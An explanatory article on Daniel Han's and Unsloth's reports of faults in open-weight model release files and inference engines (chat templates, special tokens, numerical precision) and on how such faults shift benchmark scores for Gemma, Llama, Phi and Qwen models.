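# What Daniel Han's bug findings imply for trust in open-model benchmarks

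## What does an open-weight release contain, and why does Daniel Han check it?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Well-known families include Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen. The weights are billions of numbers, and software must load them and do the right arithmetic in the right order, so developers publish other files with them. The tokenizer turns text into the numbered units (tokens) that a model reads and writes. The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the exact text format used in training. Configuration files hold settings such as the number of layers or the token that ends a reply, and reference code usually shows how to do the computation. Together with the weights, these make up the release files.

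Since March 2024, Daniel Han has published reports of many errors in the files in open-weight releases and in the programs that run them. Han co-founded Unsloth, a company that makes software for fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on new data. The errors matter for benchmarks, the standard question sets people use to compare models, because a benchmark score depends on more than the weights, although people usually quote it as if it measured the weights alone. The score also depends on the other release files, the number format, the inference engine (the software that runs the model, such as Hugging Face's transformers library, vLLM or llama.cpp) and the evaluation harness (the code that gives the model the questions and scores its answers).

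In *Low Level Technicals of LLMs* (Han, 2024), a conference workshop, an audience member described a Gemma 2B model that someone had fine-tuned before Unsloth released its fixes to the Gemma code. After the fixes, the model reportedly scored higher on a leaderboard even though its weights had not changed. This is one person's report, and several fixes had gone in at once, so Han declined to say which of them had helped.

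### From a question to tokens

Suppose a harness takes the question "What is 17 × 6?" from a mathematics benchmark, with 102 as the reference answer. A model trained for conversation learned from questions wrapped in special tokens, which mark structure instead of representing text. They mark where the user's turn starts and ends and where the model's reply starts. The chat template adds these tokens, and it can be an elaborate program. The template in ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF*, a version of a small Qwen model for llama.cpp, loops over the messages, can number the images and videos, inserts a description of any available tools, and halts with an error if a system message contains an image.

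Templates commonly have a switch called "add generation prompt". With the switch on, the string ends with the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model starts its answer next. The switch stays off for training examples because they already contain the answer. If a harness leaves it off at test time, the string stops after the user's turn, and the model may continue the user's message or produce stray markers before it answers 17 × 6.

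Very small differences in this string can change the reply. Daniel Han and his brother Michael, the founders of Unsloth, gave Gemma the same knock-knock joke under four settings in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (Daniel and Michael, 2024). With the correct format, the model replied "Gemma who?". Without the token that marks the beginning of the text, it repeated "Knock knock." Without one newline after the marker that opens the model's turn, it began "Sure, here is the complete response:". With the end-of-turn marker printed in Google's technical report, it replied "Gemma what?". None of the runs crashed, so a harness would have recorded all four replies, and only their content would have hinted that three of the prompts were malformed.

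Next the tokenizer cuts the string into tokens and replaces each with its number. A vocabulary of 32,000 entries uses the numbers 0 to 31,999, and each number identifies one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. The model computes with that row, a list of perhaps 2,048 or 4,096 values. If two versions of a tokenizer split the same sentence differently, the model receives different rows. Han pointed to variants of the Mistral, Llama and Mixtral tokenizers that handle spaces differently. A template can also include a token whose row the developer never trained, so the model receives values with no learned meaning.

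Three special tokens come up again and again in Han's findings.

The beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token marks the start of the text, and many models need exactly one. The most common mistake is to include two, because the template writes a BOS into the string and the tokenizer then adds another. Han (2024) reported in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that a model fine-tuned with two BOS tokens loses accuracy when run with one, though he gave no figure. The extra token is easy to miss in the readable prompt, so it is safer to check the list of token IDs.

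A model stops generating text because it has learned to produce an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, or an end-of-turn token that serves the same purpose, and because the engine halts when that token appears.

Hardware processes several examples at once as a rectangular block, so shorter examples are filled out with padding tokens to match the longest. Training code then masks the padding, which means it leaves those positions out of the error the model learns from. This causes a problem when a release gives padding and EOS the same number. Suppose a sequence has one content token, number 42, followed by EOS, number 2, and two padding positions. If padding is also number 2, the sequence is [42, 2, 2, 2], and a rule that masks every 2 masks the EOS too, so the model gets no training signal for stopping. If padding has its own number, say 0, the sequence is [42, 2, 0, 0] and the EOS is not masked.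 Han described the symptom as endless generation. Because the fault takes effect in fine-tuning, it can harm the models that people build on a release while the developer's own model still scores normally.

### From tokens to a mark

The engine now runs the rows through the model's layers, storing each number in a particular format, or precision. The float32 format uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. The bfloat16 format uses 16 bits and covers the same range of magnitudes, but keeps only two or three digits. The float16 format also uses 16 bits, with finer steps than bfloat16 but a much smaller range. Engines mostly use the 16-bit formats because they halve the memory and the rounding does little harm in most of the arithmetic.

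Some bugs affect only long inputs. Gemma tracks word order with rotary position embedding, which rotates parts of each token's internal representation through angles that depend on the token's position in the text. Daniel and Michael found that Keras, a neural-network library, stored those positions in bfloat16 when set to mixed precision. Between 4,096 and 8,192, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 32, so positions 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192 and no longer showed which token came first. The format represents whole numbers up to 256 exactly, so this rounding would not change the positions in a prompt as short as "What is 17 × 6?" A benchmark of short questions could therefore miss the bug entirely, even if the bug affected results on a benchmark of long documents.

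An engine should match the arithmetic of the original implementation, even when more precise arithmetic is available. Gemma multiplies each embedding row by the square root of its length. For a length of 3,072 the root is 55.4256, which Google's code rounds to 55.5 in bfloat16. If training used 55.5, the weights adapted to that value, and an engine that uses 55.4256 runs a slightly different model. The activation function, a simple curve applied to the values inside each layer, must also match. Gemma's weights go with an approximate version of a curve called GELU, so substituting the exact formula is a bug. *Daniel Han*, a profile by AI Engineer, the conference where Han gave these talks, describes his requirement that a fix match the original implementation, even if another formula looks better on paper.

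Many people never run a model at the precision it was released in. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some fidelity. According to Unsloth's *Qwen3.8*, a guide to running that model family at home, the 27-billion-parameter version needs 56 GB of memory in bfloat16, 31 GB at 8 bits, 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits and 7 to 8 GB at 1 bit. Quantized models usually come as GGUF files, the format that llama.cpp and related programs read. A GGUF file conveniently packs the weights together with the settings and the chat template. But whoever makes the file copies the template into it, and that copy does not change when the developer later repairs the original.

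Unsloth reports about 72% "top-1" accuracy for one of its smallest quantized Qwen3.8 files, which is 89% smaller than the original. This means the compressed model's most likely next token matches the full model's about 72% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, the two models would produce the same 32 tokens in a row about three times in 100,000. Differently worded responses can still reach the correct answer, so the loss in benchmark scores may be far smaller than that figure suggests. Unsloth considers the single-token figure a poor guide to real use and has added a test that compares 32-token continuations on 300 prompts. Whatever the size of the loss, it would be a mistake to read a score from such a file as a score for Qwen3.8 itself.

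After its last layer, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The engine picks one according to its sampling settings, appends it and repeats the process. One setting is temperature, and raising it increases the chance of picking unlikely tokens. For Qwen3.8-27B, Unsloth's guide recommends a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering and 0.7 when it does not. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, and the guide recommends 0.95 with reasoning and 0.80 without. A tester who uses one mode's settings for the other changes the test conditions, perhaps without noticing.

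Finally, the harness has to extract the answer from the reply. If the model writes "17 × 6 = 102", a rule that takes the first number extracts 17 and marks the reply wrong. A rule that takes the last number correctly extracts 102, but it fails too if a faulty stop setting lets the model go on to write another sum. AI Engineer lists answer-extraction errors and changes in inference software among Han's criticisms of benchmarks, since both can change a score when the model's ability has not changed.

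How far an error spreads depends on who made it. A wrong template in the developer's release affects everyone who uses that template, in any engine. A rounding error in Keras affects only people who run the model in Keras, and a bad GGUF file from Unsloth affects only people who download that file. All three errors often produce fluent text with a somewhat lower score, which looks just like a weaker model from the outside.

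### Why the developer's own score can still be right

Even a company with Google's resources can publish a model whose public version misbehaves, probably because the developer was not running that version. A laboratory trains and tests a model in its own code, often on its own hardware. Outside users run it in transformers, Keras, vLLM or llama.cpp, and each of these needs its own version of the computation, including the activation function, the rounding, the order of operations and the handling of positions. Each rewrite can introduce errors, and the developer's internal tests will not catch them if they never run the rewritten code.

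Sometimes the rewrite does not exist. At Han's workshop, an audience member wanted to move NVIDIA's Nemotron model into transformers. NVIDIA's NeMo framework could extract the weights but did not supply the code that transformers would need, so somebody would have had to reconstruct the computation by hand.

The position error is the best evidence in Han's early work for the explanation. Daniel and Michael compared Keras with Google DeepMind's own Gemma code and found that DeepMind's version kept positions as 32-bit integers, which can represent 8,190 and 8,191 exactly. They also checked this on TPUs, Google's AI chips. So the developer had a correct implementation while a public library had a faulty one. The comparison cannot establish which code produced the scores that Google announced. Han read the code DeepMind had published, which is as close as an outsider can get, but his account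 is not a statement from Google about its evaluation runs, so the explanation is probable but still an inference.

If it holds, the announced score is fair to the weights, but downloaders cannot reproduce it until somebody fixes the public code. An independent tester who gets a lower score might suspect the developer of inflating its results when the cause is a bug in a library. But a developer that runs its benchmarks on its own faulty public files will publish a score that is too low.

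### Daniel Han and Unsloth

Han's background is in numerical computing. He worked at NVIDIA in Sydney from December 2018 to February 2020, speeding up machine-learning algorithms, and also developed a library called HyperLearn with his brother. According to AI Engineer, the two launched Unsloth in December 2023. Its software makes fine-tuning faster and use less memory by replacing standard operations with hand-written ones. Anyone who does that has to compare the results with the original, layer by layer, to be sure that nothing has changed. When the original exists in several versions that disagree, the comparison reveals other people's mistakes. Han checked Gemma because training losses, which measure a model's error during training, did not agree as they should have.

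In March 2024 Daniel and Michael described themselves as "just 2 brothers with 0 revenue or funding" and asked readers for donations. Their company, Unsloth, then joined the Summer 2024 group of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, whose page *Unsloth AI* lists a team of eight. Its investors now include the venture firm Lightspeed. *James Alcorn*, a partner's profile on Lightspeed's site, lists Unsloth among his investments, but without the funding stage and year given for the others. Zero G Talent's *Unsloth AI*, a job-site listing, gives a total of $540,000 raised, with the last round in September 2024. It does not mention Lightspeed, so the total may well be out of date. The same listing reproduces a hiring pitch that names Logan Kilpatrick, who works on AI products at Google, as a backer. Google makes Gemma, one of the models Han checks.

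Unsloth gives most of its work away. Its core package and web interface are open source, and its desktop app is free. In 2025, Unsloth's *Pricing* also listed Pro and Enterprise plans for training on several graphics processors, but the free package has since gained that ability, so the paid offer may have changed. Daniel and Michael (2026), in *Unsloth Joins PyTorch Ecosystem*, counted more than 250 million model downloads and said that Unsloth had become the tenth most-followed organisation on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Local Model Watch's *Unsloth v0.1.927-beta公開* (2026) reports a new software version on 4 December 2026 that runs the recent Qwen4-35B-A3B, and Unsloth offers its own quantized files of that model.

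Unsloth markets itself partly through bug-finding, so each fault it announces in someone else's release also gives people a reason to download Unsloth's version. It lists its fixes to gpt-oss (OpenAI's open-weight model), Qwen3, Llama 4, Mistral, Gemma and Phi-4 among its software's features. Han's founder profile at Y Combinator advertises "20+ bugs" found and fixed, and the company describes itself in its hiring pitch as "known for fixing critical bugs".

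## What was wrong with Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen, and how often does this happen?

The faults that Han and others have reported since 2024 range from a misprint in a technical report to a template that can crash a server. Most involve numerical precision, special tokens, or templates and settings. In 2026, many were also found in the inference engines, outside the developer's files.

### Precision

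On 6 March 2024 Daniel and Michael published eight findings about Gemma, six of them about arithmetic. The position error described earlier occurs because a bfloat16 number has only eight significant binary digits. Between 4,096 and 8,192 the first digit is worth 4,096 and the eighth is worth 4,096 ÷ 128 = 32, so the format can hold only multiples of 32, and every position from 8,177 to 8,191 is rounded to 8,192. The transformers library had essentially the same fault as Keras, and version 4.38.2 corrected it.

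The same rule explains Gemma's multiplier of 55.5. Between 32 and 64, representable values are 0.25 apart, and the rounded multiplier is 0.13% too high. The smaller Gemma 2B has rows of 2,048 values. The square root of 2,048 is 45.2548, which rounds to 45.25 and is only 0.01% too low. Anyone who compared engines on the 2B model alone could easily have missed the difference.

Some of the findings are about when to round. Gemma's normalization step, which keeps the values in each layer at a similar scale, multiplies by a stored weight plus one. Just above 1, bfloat16 can only represent numbers in steps of 1/128, so a stored weight of 0.003 would be lost when added to 1. Daniel and Michael therefore do this step in float32 and round at the end. Llama's version rounds earlier, so code adapted from Llama would get Gemma slightly wrong. Dividing by a number is mathematically the same as multiplying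 by its reciprocal, but the results can differ on a computer, which rounds the reciprocal and then rounds the product. With three decimal digits, 3 ÷ 3 is 1, while 3 × 0.333 is 0.999. Daniel and Michael copied DeepMind's order of operations for the rotation angles, and the error fell.

The GELU mismatch is even smaller. Exact GELU multiplies an input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it, and the approximation replaces that probability with a formula based on the hyperbolic tangent. For an input of 1, the exact version gives 0.8413 and the approximation gives 0.8412. The two never differ by much more than 0.0005. No single value would look wrong, but the discrepancy recurs in every layer. Daniel and Michael sent a correction to the PyTorch version of Gemma and were preparing one for transformers.

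All six bugs were in how people ran Gemma, and the weights were fine. Google's own report misprinted the end-of-turn marker.

### Special tokens

Daniel and Michael called the missing BOS token the most important of the eight bugs for anyone fine-tuning Gemma. With Llama 3, people tended to make the opposite mistake and train with two BOS tokens, mostly because of how they combined the template and the tokenizer. According to Han, llama.cpp now prints a warning when it detects two BOS tokens.

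Llama 3 had another problem, which affected people who fine-tuned its base model. Meta published a base model, which only continues text, and an Instruct model trained for conversation. In the base model, the tokens that mark turns and headers are untrained, as are about 250 reserved tokens, and some of their embedding rows are zero. Han thinks Meta zeroed rows on purpose because the base model never uses those tokens. But people fine-tuned the base model with the Instruct template, which uses the turn and header tokens throughout, and training then produced invalid numbers. Han recommends filling the empty rows with the average of the trained rows only, since including the untrained rows would pull the average toward zero. It seems harsh to call this a bug in Llama 3, since the base model works as Meta intended, but nothing in the files stops a user from combining it with the Instruct template.

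Phi-4 is a clearer case. Unsloth's *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that Microsoft's tokenizer used a single end-of-text token for BOS, EOS and padding. In conversation, however, the model finishes a reply with an end-of-turn marker. An engine set to stop at end-of-text treats that marker as part of the answer and prints it. In *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that this explained the strange suffixes in his own experiments a few days earlier. He saw the symptom independently but took the diagnosis from Unsloth.

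Using the same token for padding and EOS also causes the endless output described earlier, so Unsloth changed Phi-4's padding token to an unused placeholder. Han had already found the same problem in Phi-3, and *Qwen 2.5 Coder Fine-tuning* (Han and Han, 2024) warned that Qwen 2.5's padding token would also produce "infinite generations" after fine-tuning. Training code avoids the problem if it masks padding by position rather than by token ID. That may be why the problem kept recurring, because developers whose own training code works that way would never notice the padding error in the public file.

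Qwen 2.5's base model had the same problem as Llama 3. Han and Han plotted its embeddings and found that the two markers that open and close a turn were untrained. In the Instruct model, the embeddings of these markers had moved apart.

### Templates and settings

Phi-4's template always opened a new assistant turn at the end of the string, even after a finished conversation, as if the "add generation prompt" setting were always on. Most serving software is written for templates that do this only when the setting is on, so the prompt could end up with an extra opening marker.

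Phi-3 uses a sliding window, so each token can draw directly only on a fixed stretch of recent text. Han mentioned briefly in a talk that the window should be set to 2,048 instead of 2,047. Even if he is right, a prompt shorter than the window would be unaffected.

The template faults of 2026 mostly concern tool calling, where the model writes a request for other software, such as a weather lookup, and then reads the result. The request contains the tool's name and arguments, such as a city. When the result comes back, the template has to write the earlier request into the prompt again so that the model has both. Many programs store the arguments as a string of text in JSON format, but Qwen3.5's template expects to loop over a dictionary, a structure with separate names and values, and fails when given a string. A first call can therefore succeed and the next step fail. The forum user fcorneli,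 in *Qwen 3.5 tool calling*, got it working by patching LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, to pass a dictionary. The template could be changed instead, so whose bug it was is partly a matter of opinion.

On 5 March 2026 Unsloth's *Qwen3.5* announced that changes to the template had improved tool calling, and said the fix applied to any format and "any uploader". Others confirm that something was broken, but their accounts are more complicated. In *Stable tool calling for Qwen 3.5 27B/35B on vLLM*, allanchan339 (2026), who had run the 27-billion-parameter model for about a month, traced failures to both the template and vLLM's parser, the code that picks tool calls out of the model's reply. A user who posted *Qwen3.5 Tool Calling finally fixed (possibly)* on NVIDIA's forum still had silent failures in long tasks "even with the unsloth fix". That user was testing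 another template with a different parser and thought the combination promising.

The chat template problems continued after Qwen3.5. Unsloth advertises better handling of nested tool arguments in both *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* and its August 2026 guide to Qwen3.8. According to *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, the official Qwen3.6 template crashes in long agent sessions when the only "user" messages left are tool results, because it looks for a human question and finds none. *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* reports that arguments in JSON strings still crash the server under the official template. Its fix is ported from allanchan339's work on the earlier models.

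A fix can create a new problem. A commit from danielhanchen, Han's Hugging Face account, changed the template for GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The change makes the template check that a tool call's arguments are a dictionary before looping over them. If they are a string, the template writes only the tool's name. The server stays up, but the model no longer receives the arguments from its own tool call.

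DeepSeek avoids part of this problem. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, which reproduces the developer's notes, says the release provides Python scripts with test cases instead of a template in the usual format. Someone still has to write a template for programs that need one. Unsloth's *deepseek v4* reports checking Unsloth's template against the official scripts on more than 4,000 conversations. Other developers could make this kind of check possible by publishing test cases too.

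### Gemma 4 and the engines

Google released Gemma 4 at the start of April 2026. By 8 April, Unsloth (2026) had listed seven corrections to llama.cpp and four problems in training or in transformers. One llama.cpp correction switched on the BOS token in a conversion script, so Gemma's missing-BOS problem had returned after two years, this time in the code that makes GGUF files. Another correction made llama.cpp read a setting that caps the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. The cap squeezes large scores together without changing their order, so a test that always picks the most likely token would give the same answers with or without it, but a test that samples at random might not.

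Unsloth's *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide* explains the causes of two of the transformers faults. To save memory, some Gemma 4 models let later layers reuse results computed by earlier ones, and a setting gives the number of layers that do so. The transformers code used a negative index to remove that many entries from the end of a list. The number is 0 for the two larger models, and Python treats -0 as 0, so the code removed every entry instead of none. It then built a cache with no layers, and the model crashed on its first step.

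The smaller models do share results, and transformers kept those results only in the cache. With the cache off, the later layers computed their own values from the wrong inputs. Unsloth asked the E2B model "What is 1+1?" and got the right answer with the cache on and multilingual gibberish with it off. After the fix, both settings gave identical output. People normally leave the cache on when they run a model, but common fine-tuning setups turn it off, so the fault mainly affected training.

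The other two faults also affected training. One is a constant of minus one billion in the audio code, which stops the program on older graphics cards because float16 can't go below minus 65,504. The other inflated the reported training error to 300 or 400, instead of the normal 10 to 15, when people combined several small batches into each update.

Unsloth said these bugs had not originated with Unsloth, which fits the evidence, since the corrections are to other people's code. It also described the bugs as "universal", which goes too far, because a bug in llama.cpp cannot affect somebody who runs the model in vLLM. Unsloth's release note for the same update added that Gemma 4 training now worked properly "only in Unsloth", a claim that also promotes its own product.

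Google's files also had faults. On 11 April Unsloth updated its GGUF files with Google's corrections to the chat template, which had improved tool calling. An automated post on Google's Hugging Face page, *Chat template may re-inject prior-turn reasoning during multi-turn tool use*, reports that the template also puts the model's earlier private reasoning back into each new prompt during a series of tool calls. A modified version of Gemma 4 produced repetitive loops in 4 of 12 runs with that reasoning included, and in none once it was removed. This was a small test on a third party's modified model, and the post says only that Google's models "may be vulnerable". Single-question benchmarks don't use this part of the template.

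In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user on vLLM's forum reported what looks like the opposite bug, in which the template vLLM recommends leaves out reasoning during tool calls. If the user meant earlier reasoning, the two posts report opposite behaviours as faults. Only Google knows which format the model was trained on, so an outsider can show that two templates differ but not which one is wrong.

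The table below lists the main cases. A bug counts as confirmed if its correction was accepted, although in several rows Unsloth is the source for that acceptance.

| Release | Fault | Where it lay | What it affected | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | Rounded positions, exact GELU | Keras, transformers | Inference and fine-tuning | transformers corrected the positions |
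| Llama 3 (2024) | Two BOS tokens | Users' fine-tuning code | Fine-tuned models | llama.cpp added a warning |
| Phi-3 (2024) | Window of 2,047; padding same as EOS | Microsoft's settings | Long inputs; fine-tuning | Han alone |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | Wrong padding token | Alibaba's tokenizer settings | Fine-tuning | Han and Han alone |
| Phi-4 (2025) | Wrong EOS, padding and assistant prompt | Microsoft's tokenizer and template | Inference and fine-tuning | Willison, for the stray markers |
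| GLM-4.7 (2025) | Handling of tool arguments | Z.ai's template | Inference with tools | danielhanchen alone |
| Qwen3.5 (2026) | Handling of tool arguments | Alibaba's template, vLLM's parser | Inference with tools | allanchan339, fcorneli |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Missing BOS, unread score cap, cache errors | llama.cpp, transformers | Inference and fine-tuning | llama.cpp accepted corrections |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Tool-calling format | Google's template | Inference with tools | Google corrected the template |
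| Mistral Medium 3.5 (2026) | Unspecified implementation problems | transformers, GGUF files | Not stated | Unsloth alone |
| Qwen3.6 (2026) | Crash in long agent sessions | Alibaba's template | Inference with tools | *buun Qwen3.6 chat template* |
| Qwen3.8 (2026) | Crash on arguments in JSON strings | Alibaba's template | Inference with tools | *Enhanced Qwen 3.8 Chat Templates for vLLM* |

Five of the twelve rows cover bugs that affect only tool use, and all five date from 2025 or later. Templates have grown more complicated as people have begun using open models as agents. A benchmark of single questions would miss all five.

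### How often?

The eleven faulty releases in the table come from six developers, and Unsloth's list of fixes adds OpenAI's gpt-oss and another Meta release, Llama 4. The table doesn't show how often releases are faulty, because nobody has counted the ones without faults. Unsloth advertises support for more than 500 models. The eleven faulty releases would be about 2% of the total if people had examined 500 models as closely as they examined Gemma, but 73% if they had examined only fifteen. Han also tends to look at prominent models and at those whose training error seems off, so the models he examines are probably more likely than average to have faults.

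It is also unclear what to count. Gemma 1's eight findings include a misprint. The string-argument fault in Qwen could count once, or again for each new generation. A "fix" is also often an added convenience. Unsloth's template for DeepSeek-V3.1 opens with the label "template fixes", followed by a default value for a switch that the calling program may have left unset. Unsloth's Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 files add a "developer" role so that coding agents such as Codex work. The buun template's numbered fixes go up to at least 23, and number 23 is an option to keep or drop earlier reasoning. A raw total would give each of these the same weight as a cache fault that turns "1 + 1" into gibberish.

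The 2025 study *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* sorted bugs from five engines, including llama.cpp and vLLM, into 28 root causes and found similar patterns across engines. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) gives that study's total as 929 bugs and notes that over 35% caused no crash, only symptoms such as wrong output or a hang. It also cites an analysis of transformers and vLLM in which existing tests had missed most of the bugs. This is good evidence that engines often fail without crashing, as they did with Gemma 4, but it does not show what share of model releases the bugs affected.

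*How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) counted 137,196 changes to tokenizer configuration files on Hugging Face, almost as many as the 137,669 to a common type of weight file. Developers often change the two together, so many of these edits are probably routine updates rather than repairs. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) does give a rate, but only for under-trained tokens. It found them in every model it tested, typically making up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary, or 32 to 320 tokens in a vocabulary of 32,000. Most of them do no harm until a template or a user includes one. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) comes closest to a survey of current releases. It examined how the tokenizers of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face declare special tokens, but it treated this as a security question and did not check the tokenizers for errors in general.

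Releasebot's *Unsloth Release Notes* (2026), which runs to 4 December, covers two of the newest releases, Qwen4-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and mentions no faults in either developer's files. This doesn't show that the files are free of faults, because the notes mostly announce features and some earlier faults were found only after weeks of use.

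## How far do such faults move benchmark scores?

For most of these faults, nobody ran a benchmark before and after the repair. The best evidence comes from Llama 4, where there are scores from before and after a single correction.

### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and the larger Maverick, in April 2025. Unsloth (2025) described three faults in how public software ran them.

The first fault was in the scaling of the rotary position embedding. Scaling slows some of the rotations that encode position, so that a model can handle longer texts. Meta changed Scout's scaling settings in its official files, and Unsloth helped make the corresponding change in llama.cpp. The commit *fix* also added a missing scaling factor to Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications. Unsloth gives no benchmark score for this repair.

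The other two faults were in a normalization step. An attention layer compares a "query" vector from the current token with "key" vectors from earlier tokens to decide which of those tokens to draw on. Llama 4 first scales these vectors to a standard size by dividing each by √(m + ε), where m is the mean of its squared entries and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Meta's configuration file sets ε to 0.00001, but llama.cpp and transformers used 0.000001. The wrong constant makes the result 4.4% too large when m = 0.0001, but only about five parts in a million too large when m = 1, a difference too small for bfloat16 to represent. The error therefore matters only if some vectors are close to zero. Unsloth gives no score for this repair either.

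The last fault was cruder. An attention layer has several "heads", each of which makes its own comparison and needs its own normalization, but the faulty code shared one normalization across all of them. Suppose two heads have vectors with typical sizes of 1 and 3. Separate normalization brings both to 1. Shared normalization divides both by √5, the typical size of the two together, and leaves them at 0.45 and 1.34. If that happens to both queries and keys, the first head's comparison scores shrink to a fifth of their proper value and the second head's grow to 1.8 times theirs.

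According to Unsloth, fixing this raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, from 68.58% to 71.53%. Unsloth credits the fix to Meta's Llama 4 team and vLLM, though some secondary reports credit Unsloth.

The 2.95-point gain is far too large to be luck. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a score near 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 12,000), or 0.4 points. If the two runs had used different questions, the standard error of the difference would be 0.6 points, a fifth of the gain. Both runs used the same questions, so it should be even smaller.

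Meta's *Llama 4* page gives MMLU-Pro scores of 74.3% for Scout and 80.5% for Maverick. Unsloth does not say which model scored 71.53%, but it looks like Scout. If so, the fix closed about half of the gap to Meta's figure, leaving 2.8 points. Other bugs or a different prompt could account for the rest.

Digits, an accounting-software company and outside user, saw a similar jump. It had been puzzled that Scout did worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B in its own tests. Digits' *Significant Performance Improvements in Llama-4-Scout with Latest vLLM Updates* reports that Scout's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 51.9% after a vLLM update, putting it ahead of the older model. The update included the normalization fix and several other changes, so the whole 5.5-point gain can't be attributed to one bug. Still, anyone choosing between the two models a few weeks earlier would have picked the wrong one for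 this task.

### Phi-4

The leaderboard results for Phi-4 are much harder to interpret. Unsloth corrected the stop token, padding token and template in January 2025, then submitted its version to the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face ran the same tests on thousands of models. In a short announcement, Unsloth said its versions ranked "even higher" than Microsoft's. In a longer post, it claimed only that they did "better or on par", and drew partly on reports from Reddit users.

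A reader then compared Microsoft's and Unsloth's entries with an unofficial copy of Phi-4 that lacked the corrections. Both did better than the copy on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but much worse on MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories). Another reader pointed out that the original and the corrected version both scored just over 12% on MATH, while Microsoft had reported 80.4%. Han disputed the leaderboard figure, saying his fixes had raised the score to 20%.

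Han said he was baffled and offered two guesses. The first was that the unofficial copy had run without a chat template, which would raise its MATH score and drastically lower its IFEval score. OSS Report's *phi 4*, a page about the model, quotes a leaderboard entry that fits this pattern, with 31.6% on MATH and 5.9% on IFEval. Microsoft's own IFEval test gave 63.0%. The second guess was that the leaderboard accepted only answers in one exact format.

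There is good evidence for the second guess. The leaderboard showed each model five worked examples and required its answer to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A model that wrote "So it's 1/9" got no credit, even if 1/9 was right. *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* (invalid-access, 2024), a forum post from July 2024, pointed out that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored only 2.72%. Hugging Face staff blamed the format for another low score when they replied to ChuckMcSneed's complaint in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*.

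Hugging Face eventually replaced the scorer and regraded all 3,751 submitted models, whose weights had not changed. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average model gained 4.66 points. Qwen models more than doubled their scores, and DeepSeek models almost tripled theirs, because they usually put the answer in a box that the old scorer could not read. Some models rose 200 places or more in the rankings.

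The two guesses may describe the same cause. Without a template, a model tends to continue the pattern of the worked examples, including their final sentence. With a template, it answers in its own format, as it would in a conversation, and the old scorer marks the answer wrong. That would explain why a corrected template coincided with a lower MATH score, although nobody seems to have tested this on Phi-4.

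Microsoft's 80.4% is also the wrong comparison, because the leaderboard used only the 1,324 hardest MATH problems, while the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) used the prompts and answer extraction of OpenAI's simple-evals. The *Phi-4* page from the research group Epoch AI gives a fairer comparison, listing 65% on problems of the hardest level. Its 56% on the hardest part of GPQA matches Microsoft's own figure. So the weights can reach about 65% on such problems, and most of the drop to 12% or 20% must come from the leaderboard's prompts and scoring.

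That leaves the value of Unsloth's repairs unknown, because a scorer that costs a model 45 points drowns out whatever they added.

### Reproducing MMLU

Reported scores can be hard to reproduce even on MMLU, which is older and easier than MMLU-Pro and looks simple to run. It has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. To measure how much accuracy Gemma 3 and Llama 4 lost to quantization, Unsloth first tried "many open-source frameworks" on the unquantized models, and none reproduced the reported scores of 78.6% and 79.6%. Unsloth then wrote its own harness from the original MMLU code and came within 0.1 points of them.

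The post doesn't name the frameworks or give their scores, so readers can't tell how badly they failed. Building a harness to match a known number is also risky, because the builder may stop looking for mistakes once the number comes out right. This is less of a worry here because the same code matched models from two developers. More strangely, the post puts the full-precision Gemma 3 27B at 71.5%, seven points below 78.6%, and doesn't comment on the difference. The higher figure may be for the base model and the lower one for the version trained for conversation.

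Unsloth's figures for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are more informative. A simple harness, which takes the answer letter with the highest probability, gave 67.8%. But Llama's tokenizer has separate tokens for "A" and for "A" with a space in front. Suppose a model gives 30% to "A", 20% to the spaced "A", 35% to "B" and 5% to the spaced "B". Counting only the unspaced tokens gives B as the answer, but adding the two forms of each letter gives A. Adding them raised Llama's score to 68.2%.

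A faulty implementation gave a score of about 35%. Guessing would score 25%, so the fault cut the model's margin over guessing from 43 points to about 10. Unsloth doesn't explain the fault. A score of 35% is believable for a small model, so a tester could easily miss the bug.

Hugging Face had run into the same problem earlier. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes several ways to run and score this one test and warns readers to be careful about which published numbers they believe.

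### Rounding and hardware

Even a correct setup does not give the same score every time. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the bfloat16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so adding less than about 0.0039 to 1 leaves it at 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 therefore gives 1, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. Graphics processors add in different orders depending on the chip model, how many chips share the work and how many questions they process at once. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

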